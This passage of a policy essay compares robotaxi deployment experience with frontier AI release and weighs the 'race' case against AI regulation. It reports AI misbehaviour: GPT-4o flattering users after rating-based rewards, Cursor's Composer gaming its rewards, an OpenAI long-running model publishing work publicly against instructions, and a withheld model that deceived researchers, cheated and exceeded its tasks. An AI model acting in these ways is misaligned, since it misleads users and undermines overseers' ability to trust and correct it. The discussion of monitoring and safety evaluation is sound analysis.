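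The model also assumes that one company serves every customer in each period, so the loser learns nothing. But no robotaxi fleet can yet serve a whole country, and a company that loses San Francisco can still learn in Dallas.

In a non-technical article, Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, conclude that customer data creates a strong position only if its value is high, lasting and proprietary, with few substitutes, and if rivals find the resulting improvements hard to copy. Robotaxis meet some of these conditions:

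- The value is high. Most products gain little from going from 99% to 99.99% accuracy, but in a car that difference can save lives. Hagiu and Wright use driving as an example of a field where rare cases matter, such as a dust storm.
- The value lasts fairly well, because a rare event recorded years ago is still useful. New sensors or a new type of driving model would reduce it.
- There are more and more substitutes, such as simulators and supervised miles from customers' cars.
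- Copying is only partly possible. Rivals can watch how a Waymo behaves at a junction, but they can't see the software that controls it.

Waymo's record somewhat weakens the argument from rare cases, since its cars came close to their current injury crash rate within a few million driverless miles. The leader's extra miles could still matter for rare and very serious crashes.

Robotaxi data also does little to tie riders to a company. A smart thermostat learns its owner's habits, and a new brand would have to learn them again, but a Waymo learns about roads, so a rider who switches to Tesla loses almost nothing. In a later article, *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright say that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in.

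Robotaxis may also have an ordinary network effect, because a bigger fleet in a city means shorter waits, which attract more riders. But the effect is local, so a thousand cars in Phoenix don't shorten waits in Miami. A follower with enough money can also put a large fleet into one city at once.

### How the leaders' early starts fared

Baidu reached a scale similar to Waymo's despite Waymo's early start. Around 2019 Waymo had driven more miles than all its Chinese rivals together. By mid-2025 Baidu's Apollo Go was giving as many rides as Waymo gave in California, and by the start of 2026 the two companies' lifetime ride totals were close.

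Its head start may still have kept Waymo ahead in skill, which ride totals don't measure. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, said in November 2026 that robotaxis were about ten times safer than human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Baidu hasn't published crash rates, so nobody outside the company can check whether that is true of its cars.

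Waymo has since pulled ahead again, with 270 million miles to Apollo Go's 242 million. If Apollo Go's supervised miles are counted at full value, Waymo's edge on the 20% curve is now about 4%. It will grow to about 12% if both companies keep driving at their present rates for a year. Waymo owes this growth mainly to $5 billion of new debt and to demand in California. Experience may have helped it raise the money, in which case its advantage is compounding to some extent, but investors were also betting on Alphabet's backing.

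Cruise is a clearer case of a lost head start. General Motors spent heavily on it for years, and it ran driverless taxis in San Francisco before Tesla had any. Cruise now has no robotaxis, while Tesla's fleet is growing fast. A country's lead depends on its companies surviving long enough to use what they know.

Knowledge also moves between companies in several ways:

- Engineers change jobs. The founders of Pony.ai and WeRide worked on self-driving at Baidu before they started companies that now compete with it.
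- Companies publish research. Waymo released a driving dataset that academics use to train their own models, and its scaling study tells rivals roughly how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more data.
- Some software is open. Baidu has published code from its Apollo driving platform since 2017.
- Suppliers serve both sides. Baidu's cars use two of Nvidia's Orin chips and Pony.ai's use four, while WeRide has moved to the newer Thor, according to ChinaTalk. Nvidia can put what it learns from one customer into the tools it sells to the next.

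Irwin and Klenow point out that a country which subsidizes its own companies is partly paying for an international public good. A country that opens its roads early should likewise benefit other countries, to the extent that its companies' knowledge leaks abroad. Governments could speed up the spread of knowledge by making leading companies share their data, but Hagiu and Wright warn that companies which expect such a rule may compete less aggressively for customers.

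### Cheap cars

A technical lead may fade while other advantages persist. China's most durable advantage is probably the low price of its cars. Chinese robotaxis cost less than a third as much as Waymo's, largely because of subsidies and suppliers. Those suppliers also gain experience from ordinary electric cars, so they would keep improving even if cities stopped issuing robotaxi permits.

Waymo makes its own laser sensors, so China can't cut it off from them. But ChinaTalk expects new American companies would probably have to buy theirs from Chinese suppliers, and even Waymo's Zeekr cars have CATL batteries.

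The United States has similar power over chips. Chinese factories could make something like Nvidia's Orin, which uses a fairly old production process, but they can't make the Thor, which needs a more advanced one. Switching to a Chinese chip would also mean rewriting much of the software around it. ChinaTalk judges the American position in self-driving chips to be the stronger of the two, but weaker than the American position in chips for training large AI models. The Chinese company Horizon Robotics already has 49% of China's market for self-driving chips.

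### Agreements in other countries

Chinese companies had deployment deals in more than thirteen countries at the start of 2026, while American companies had them in two. Those numbers have since risen to at least fourteen and three. In July Apollo Go signed a memorandum to explore a service in Kazakhstan, the first by a Chinese self-driving company in Central Asia, according to Global Times' *Baidu's Apollo Go to explore deploying autonomous vehicles in Kazakhstan* (2026). Waymo plans to start in Munich in 2027 and set up subsidiaries in several European countries over the summer, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymo is expanding to Germany, with service in Munich planned for 2027*.

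The count exaggerates China's lead because it gives a memorandum in Kazakhstan the same weight as a working service in Dubai. ChinaTalk's list also includes a driverless bus at the French Open tennis tournament. The real lead is in the Middle East, where WeRide has about 600 robotaxis and Apollo Go carries paying passengers without a driver in Dubai. Apollo Go doubled its Dubai fleet in the third quarter, according to 杨.

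Elsewhere the two sides are closer:

- In London, Apollo Go began tests in July with safety operators on board, and its partner Freenow, a taxi app that Lyft owns, plans public rides from 2027 (TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026)). Waymo's own timetable had commercial service starting there in September, but in the middle of that month it still had no permit, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*.
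- In Tokyo, Waymo plans a driverless service in 2027 that would grow to about 100 cars, if regulators approve it, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).
- In Munich, Waymo planned to begin by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

Early deployment at home probably helped Chinese companies win these deals, since a foreign city would be unlikely to hire a company that had never run a driverless taxi. But Waymo had a record at least as good and went abroad more slowly. Their different motives seem more important. Chinese companies earn little and face fierce competition at home, whereas Waymo is expanding quickly in the United States, where it opened in four new cities in the first half of September.

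It is hard to say how long the foreign lead will last. Chinese companies mostly supply the technology while local partners own the cars and deal with the customers, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). This makes expansion cheap for the suppliers. ChinaTalk estimates that if a project in the Gulf failed, the Chinese supplier would lose $10,000 to $20,000 per vehicle and could move the equipment elsewhere. But a partner that deals with the customers can change suppliers. In Tokyo, passengers will be able to order either a Waymo or an ordinary taxi through the Japanese app GO, and Apollo Go's London tests run through Uber and Lyft.

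### Technical standards

Standards could make foreign deals last longer. Some Chinese companies sell vehicles, cloud services, traffic management and road sensors as a package. A city that has built its junctions around one supplier's equipment would have to pay to replace that equipment. ChinaTalk expects the next customers to be countries that already use Chinese digital infrastructure.

However, Waymo's cars don't need sensors in the road, so a city could keep its Chinese equipment and still let Waymo in. The equipment would lock out a rival only if the city required every robotaxi to use it. Vehicle safety rules offer even less advantage, because China has based its new national standard partly on United Nations rules that the United States is also helping to develop. If most countries adopt similar tests, a company that passes them in one country will find it easier to pass in another,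 wherever it started.

### Closed home markets

A company's lead in a market is most secure when its rivals are shut out. The US Commerce Department's Connected Vehicle Rule, issued in January 2025, prohibits vehicles with Chinese or Russian software because officials fear they could collect data and map infrastructure. The software ban starts with model year 2027. The rule keeps Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide out of the United States, whatever their safety records. China's limits on exporting driving data hold Tesla back there but do not shut it out.

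Europe could admit Chinese companies or exclude them. Their partnerships with European carmakers such as Stellantis may let them avoid the tariffs on Chinese electric cars. But the European Union's privacy and cybersecurity laws give regulators grounds to keep them out. China has tried to calm fears about privacy and security by exempting car data collected abroad from its own security reviews.

Closed markets protect sales, but they don't make a technical lead last in the sense of premise 4, and they may even help the follower. In Hagiu and Wright's model, the leader stays ahead because it takes all the customers and the loser stops learning. Waymo and Baidu can't do that to each other as long as the US and China keep out each other's robotaxis, because each company will go on gathering miles at home even if the other's cars drive better.

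## What frontier AI developers learn from release

Public use teaches frontier AI companies where their models fail and what users like, but it seems to add little to what the models can do. Researchers who trained models on users' conversations mostly found small gains on general tests. OpenAI disproved a famous mathematical conjecture with a model it had not released. Release also helps rivals, who can train their own models on the released model's answers. The evidence for the technical half of premise 5 is therefore weak. The best support for that half is that paying users finance the computing power for the next model.

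### How public use feeds back into a model

Engineers can tell from a robotaxi's logs whether it braked too late, but an AI company often can't see what a user does with an answer, so it has to infer the answer's quality from a few signals.

The simplest signal is a rating, such as the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that ChatGPT users can give an answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reinforcement learning combines several rewards, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

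Conversations contain more information, because people often explain what was wrong. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, classified the messages in a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Users tried again and gave some feedback in about 27% of messages, and praised the answer in only 1%.

Agents, models that carry out tasks such as editing code, leave a clearer record because the user either keeps the new code or deletes it. Companies also watch for misuse after release and use what they find to design safeguards.

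Revenue is the most indirect kind of feedback and perhaps the most important. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the revenue of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, above $65 billion a year. The Interconnects newsletter article *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that only real revenue brings in more investment, and that investment will eventually decide who can keep improving quickly. The advantage from revenue compounds, as premise 4 requires, but it does not depend on learning from users, so it is a benefit of selling early rather than of deployment experience.

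A company also needs enough computers to serve its users, and looser rules would not have helped the Chinese developer Moonshot AI when it ran short. It introduced its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

### What user data adds to ability

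Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, tested whether ordinary conversations can improve a model. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The researchers show the model the complaint and recalculate how likely it would have been to write each word of its first answer:

signal = ln(probability after seeing the complaint ÷ probability before)

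If a word's probability falls from 60% to 10%, the signal is ln(0.1 ÷ 0.6), or about −1.8, and training makes that word less likely in similar situations. Words that become more likely get a positive signal.

The team trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. The table gives the scores of one of them, Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 |
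| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Hard maths and coding requests (ArenaHard) | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 |

Every score rose slightly. A smaller version of the model gained 8 points on general helpfulness but lost about one on maths and coding. The conversations were between users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the researchers improved one company's model with conversations from another's. A developer that is behind can do the same whenever such conversations become public.

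Jin and colleagues tested what a company gains from knowing its users by training two copies of a Meta model on the same real requests. They rewarded one copy for answers that suited a profile of the user, drawn from past conversations, and trained the other with a general reward that ignored who was asking. The profiles raised the score for personalization from 53% to 61% but made almost no difference on two general tests (77.9 against 77.0, and 64.3 against 64.4), so the model learned users' tastes rather than new abilities. Because both copies were trained on real requests, the experiment doesn't show how much training on real requests helps.

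The feedback also needed cleaning. When Jin and colleagues had the model rewrite its answers to address users' complaints and trained it on the results, it gained only about 3 points. When they first used another AI model to filter out the poor examples, it gained 18 to 23. They also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but they did this with simulated users and mathematical errors that human annotators had already marked, so a company could repeat that experiment without releasing anything.

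In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) got mixed results from using users' complaints to improve training data. They had GPT-4o-mini answer real users' requests again, then trained a weaker model, Mistral-7B, on the new answers. Mistral-7B's score on a test of difficult real requests rose from −19 to 56. When GPT-4o-mini also took users' complaints into account, Mistral-7B reached only 32. On an easier test, the complaints helped slightly.

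Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback works but researchers measure it badly. They gave models a faulty answer and asked for a revision, with or without the user's comment. In real conversations, a large model fixed 89% of the problems with the comment and 70% without it, while a small model fixed 53% with it and 26% without. But when only the revision made with the comment fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision in just 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. Most of the general tests above also rely on AI judges, so they may understate how much user feedback helps.

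This is a fair criticism, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured improvements in revisions of single answers and did not train a better model. Their automatic check of whether a problem was fixed also agreed only weakly with human checks on real conversations. The large model improved less with feedback than the small one, so users' corrections may become less useful as models improve.

The best evidence from a commercial product comes from Cursor, which sells a coding tool with its own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a loop that turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version. When Cursor compared versions on live users, those with the updated model kept 2.3% more of its edits and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied messages. The gains are small, but Cursor can repeat the loop as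 often as every five hours.

Cursor still trains Composer mainly in simulated coding tasks. Jackson and colleagues say that the user is the hardest part to simulate, so real use adds the most there. This advantage may shrink, because *UserRL* (2025) found that agents trained with simulated users also did well with real ones in some tests.

Interconnects nevertheless expects feedback on agents to be the first technical area where companies that keep their models private can dominate. If so, premise 2 may become true for frontier AI in professional work. Nobody publishes a law firm's or a bank's sessions with an agent, so a follower could not use them as the researchers used the ChatGPT conversations.

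### How ratings made GPT-4o flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes in the update weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

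Several checks failed to stop OpenAI from releasing the update. It did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no test for flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but managers gave more weight to the users' approval and launched it.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI admitted in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. By 2 May it had published the fuller account. Public use exposed the fault within days, but users' approval had helped to cause it and to get it past the final check.

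Cursor had a similar problem with its coding model, Composer. Its engineers originally discarded any training example in which Composer issued a broken command, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by issuing one when it was likely to fail a task. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards.

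Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with cheating in real use, because customers complain when the work isn't done. That is probably true of code, which either runs or doesn't. But user feedback can correct only the faults that users notice and dislike, and ChatGPT's users liked being flattered.

### Gradual release as a way to learn about safety

Under its policy of "iterative deployment", OpenAI releases a model, studies how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. In 2019, it held back GPT-2 for fear of misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes this caution to the company's belief at the time that very powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It also thinks gradual release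 gives society time to adapt.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the company's document on safety and alignment but accused the company of rewriting its history, according to Fortune (2025). He saw the release of GPT-2 as an early example of the present policy, because OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He worried that the new account would make caution look like a mistake and put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to wait. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the document's clarity but strongly disagreed with several of its key assumptions.

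The main question is whether lessons from one model apply to the next. Gradual release works well if a stronger model fails in the same ways as its predecessor, only more often or with worse effects. If it fails in new ways, experience with the old model makes developers overconfident. OpenAI acknowledges that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive.

One case supports both sides. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. When a limited group inside the company used it under monitoring, it took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not caught. Once, it published its work on a public website, although its instructions were to share it only inside the company. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session rather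 than single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

Earlier models had not prepared OpenAI for this one, which supports the critics. But internal use of the new model exposed problems that the tests had missed, as OpenAI's theory predicts, without a public release. A company that can learn this much from its own staff depends less on a permissive regulator than a robotaxi company, which has to drive in a city to learn how its cars handle city traffic.

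### Progress without release

The same long-running model had already disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Other unreleased models made many of the mathematical discoveries of 2026. Because the public had never used any of these models, their abilities came mostly from computing power and laboratory training.

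Mathematics suits this kind of training because a computer or an expert can check an answer without asking a customer. User feedback may matter more for tasks such as writing a business plan, where the customer judges the quality. Sales of earlier models helped pay for the unreleased ones. Releasing the earlier models was therefore probably necessary to finance the discoveries, but there is little sign that the data from their release produced them.

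OpenAI also gave up a planned October launch by holding a model back. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. In tests, the model had deceived researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

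Customers therefore waited roughly a month longer for a better flagship model. The research group Epoch AI found that, from January 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. That implies that the frontier moves by about 2 points a month, and that the delay set OpenAI back by about a quarter of the roughly 8-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

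OpenAI lost ground in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 53. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, so OpenAI was not simply giving up first place. OpenAI also kept selling other models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, though it has not said how many customers it lost. The delay seems to have done little harm compared with China's three-month halt in issuing robotaxi permits.

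### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models give a rough measure of how quickly followers catch up, because anyone can download and test them. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also provide estimates.

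| Estimate | What it covers | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly, from photos | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

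The general lag of open-weight models behind closed ones has stayed at three or four months for over a year. By the definition in premise 4, the closed companies' lead has lasted because it has not shrunk. But the lead is short and has not grown, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have had far more users and revenue than the open-weight developers. If experience from users compounded strongly, the lag should have widened. Interconnects called it surprising that the closed companies' greater computing power had not widened it either.

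The true lag may be longer than three months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for. Interconnects also suggests that Chinese developers concentrate slightly more on test scores, and that closed models are more reliable in daily work than open ones with similar scores. It expects closed companies to pull clearly ahead eventually. In another article, Interconnects describes open models as always having to catch up, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

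### Copying a rival through its answers

Followers keep up partly through distillation, in which a company sends a large number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Liu and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B was a small example that used 20,000 conversations, and each training run took about two hours on a single graphics chip.

Interconnects says that distillation helps Chinese companies but is "not a panacea", and that new rules against it probably won't decide who leads. A company that trains on answers from a leading developer's model still has to collect them, and it does not get the developer's training methods or private records of how customers reacted.

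The effect on premise 4 is still large. Rivals can only watch a Waymo from outside, but they can ask a released AI model almost anything for a small fee. Both the leader and its followers therefore learn from a release, and the followers may learn more. Keeping a model private prevents this, at least until some of its work gets out. When OpenAI's long-running model published its result, other entrants in a public programming contest copied the method before OpenAI could withdraw it. One of them was an Anthropic model, which credited the source.

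### How frontier models differ from cars

A general-purpose model has no operating area, because people anywhere can ask it about anything. A company can limit who uses the model and which tools the model can control. OpenAI says it may restrict risky future models to trusted users or closed environments, or release only tools the model has built. These limits resemble a pilot zone, but a regulator can't use them to predict what the model will encounter.

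Harm from cars is also easier to measure, because a company can divide crashes by miles. An AI company can count conversations, but a flattering answer may lead to a bad decision weeks later, with no record like a police report to link the two. During the GPT-4o episode, the available metrics looked good while the model was giving harmful advice. Without an equivalent of the crash rate, premise 3 is much harder to test for frontier models than for robotaxis.

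A company can withdraw a closed model faster than a carmaker can fix a fleet. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in about a day, whereas Waymo's school bus update took eight weeks. But nobody can recall an open-weight model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, no laboratory can enforce a safeguard once people have downloaded the model, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hazardous cybersecurity and biology tasks in one evaluation. The Decoder reports that AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It also reports that open-weight models let users keep their data private, adapt the model, save money and rely on a model that its developer can't switch off.

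Robotaxis and frontier AI differ most in their worst outcomes. A robotaxi crash kills at most a few people, and the industry can study it and go on. OpenAI's list of possible harms from AI extends to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". Developers learn little about events of that kind from gradual release. If no such event occurs in a given period, the formula that RAND used for fatal crashes gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three per period. A model that ran for a year without a catastrophe could still cause two a year on average. OpenAI also replaced its flagship model after about two months, so no version builds up a long record.

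American robotaxi companies must report their crashes, but OpenAI published its accounts of GPT-4o and the long-running model voluntarily and decided what to include. Some AI laws now require companies to report the most serious incidents, but a model that flatters its users would probably not count as one.

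## What the argument implies for competition between states

The claim that a country that regulates AI will lose to one that doesn't holds only if a lead in AI lasts and is worth more than the harm that looser rules cause at home. Neither condition has much support for frontier models. China makes companies register a chatbot before the public can use it, but its best models are only about three months behind the American ones. The United States has no general licence for AI models, yet its government held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

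### The race argument in American policy

Some commentators go straight from robotaxis to AI policy in general. *Robotaxis*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, credits China's centralized government with its lead in driverless taxis and suggests a response in the style of *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The White House published that plan under the heading "Winning the Race". Its foreword demands "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and its first chapter is about removing "red tape and onerous regulation". The plan also treats slow adoption, rather than a shortage of good models, as the main bottleneck, and calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry. This applies the argument about deployment experience to all of AI. But Lowy praises China for state direction, whereas the plan mostly favors less government involvement.

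At the launch of the AI Action Plan, President Trump promised to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", TIME reported. Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, describes the plan as another attempt to stop American states from writing their own AI rules. The plan advises federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend money. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

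In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Illinois's governor nonetheless signed a state AI safety act in July.

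A federal law could override state AI laws and still be strict. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), senators were negotiating a bill in September that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block the release of an unsafe model. The bill would also legally require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and would let them challenge a block in court.

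The race argument has already changed one rule. In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on advanced models because he disliked the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026). The order he signed on 2 June asks companies for about a month of early access to new models, down from 90 days in the earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

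A 90-day review lasts about as long as the gap between the best closed models and the best Chinese ones, so the companies' complaint had some basis. But a company loses mainly revenue, because a review delays only the sale of its model. It can keep using the model internally and training its successor, and rivals can't train on the outputs of an unreleased model.

Anthropic warns about AI risk more than most companies, but it circulated a bill in Congress that would have limited the government's power to block AI models. Officials would have had to persuade a court that a catastrophe was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic has since promised to change the wording of that provision.

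### Calls for shared limits

Most people who want limits accept that one country would find it hard to slow down alone, and conclude that countries should slow down together. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for the world to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

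Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China, whose race is supposed to make limits impossible, did not sign either. China has a separate project, and in July it hosted the signing of an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the law firm Merits & Tree (2026).

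Some company leaders say they would accept a joint slowdown. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote both men and treat this as a coordination problem.

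The number of possible competitors makes an agreement harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at human-level general AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects can afford to train a frontier model today, so an agreement between the United States and China would probably cover most of the danger for now, though it would cover less as training gets cheaper.

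### China registers its chatbots

Since 2023, China has required companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes any chatbot for the general public. The company assesses its model's security, largely by testing whether it produces forbidden content, including political content, and files the results with the local internet regulator. A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model goes through a simpler local registration, and every app must display the name and number of the model it uses.

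China's register of generative AI services grew from 748 services at the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) to 1,245 services and 955 apps by 31 October 2026 (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). Regulators added about 50 services a month in 2026, up from about 37 a month in 2025. Apple is also on the register, and its filing was extended to tablets and laptops in November (Yicai, *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案*, 2026).

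Registration in China hasn't kept the public from using AI. The country had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, more than half of its internet users, according to TMTPost's *Number of Generative AI Users in China Hits 602 Mln* (2026). Officials also punish companies after release, and in one campaign they acted against more than 14,000 AI products, according to Merits & Tree. But a developer doesn't need to register a model that it uses only internally or offers only abroad, so the rules slow public release in China much more than research.

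### The American system without a licence

Trump expressly ruled out a mandatory licence for new models in his order of 2 June. Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to stop foreign nationals from using them. Officials were worried about the models' hacking ability. Anthropic could comply only by taking both offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a security review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

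OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this amounts to licensing without a law, published standards or judicial review. A president could use such a system to favour friendly companies, and the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over another matter. The think tank would still let a president restrict a model temporarily if courts and Congress could check the decision.

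The administration finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 29 September the heads of six companies signed an accord with Trump. The accord commits the companies to internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. It creates no legal duties, and Trump told reporters that the companies should police themselves (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

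China has stricter formal rules for market entry, but American companies face a less predictable government. A Chinese developer knows which office to apply to and what the tests cover. An American developer can usually release a model without asking, but may find out in launch week that officials object.

### What the models' standing shows

Chinese models have stayed about three months behind. If registration before release did serious damage, the gap should be large and growing.

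This comparison can't isolate the effect of registration because other things also affect the gap. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, which presumably slows Chinese developers, and American companies have more money. But distillation helps the Chinese developers. If registration delayed them by six months and distillation saved them three, the gap would look the same as if registration had delayed them by three months and distillation had made no difference.

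Still, the chip limits probably account for part of the gap, which makes it more likely that registration contributed little to it. The comparison also doesn't support the opposite claim, that strict rules helped China. It suggests that a country can check public chatbots before release without falling far behind, at least if the check mainly covers content and does not restrict research.

### When looser rules are a mistake

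Suppose two states each choose strict or loose rules for AI. The state that gets ahead gains V, and the other loses the same amount. Loose rules also cause accidents, which do harm a at home and harm b in the other state. The value of a already subtracts any benefit people get from having the technology earlier. The payoffs below are relative to both states being strict, and the numbers are invented.

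| Case | Both strict | Only this state loose | Only the rival loose | Both loose | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead lasts (V = 10), harm stays at home (a = 4, b = 0) | 0 | 6 | −10 | −4 | Loose |
| Lead lasts (V = 10), harm hits both (a = 4, b = 4) | 0 | 6 | −14 | −8 | Loose |
| Lead fades (V = 2), harm stays at home (a = 4, b = 0) | 0 | −2 | −2 | −4 | Strict |
| Lead fades (V = 2), harm hits both (a = 4, b = 4) | 0 | −2 | −6 | −8 | Strict |

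A state that loosens its rules changes its own payoff by V − a, the value of the lead minus the harm at home, whatever its rival does. Loosening is therefore a mistake whenever the lead is worth less than that harm. If the lead lasts, both states loosen and end up worse off than if both had stayed strict, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. A selfish government ignores harm to the other state when it chooses its rules, but that harm doubles what each state would gain from an agreement, from 4 to 8.

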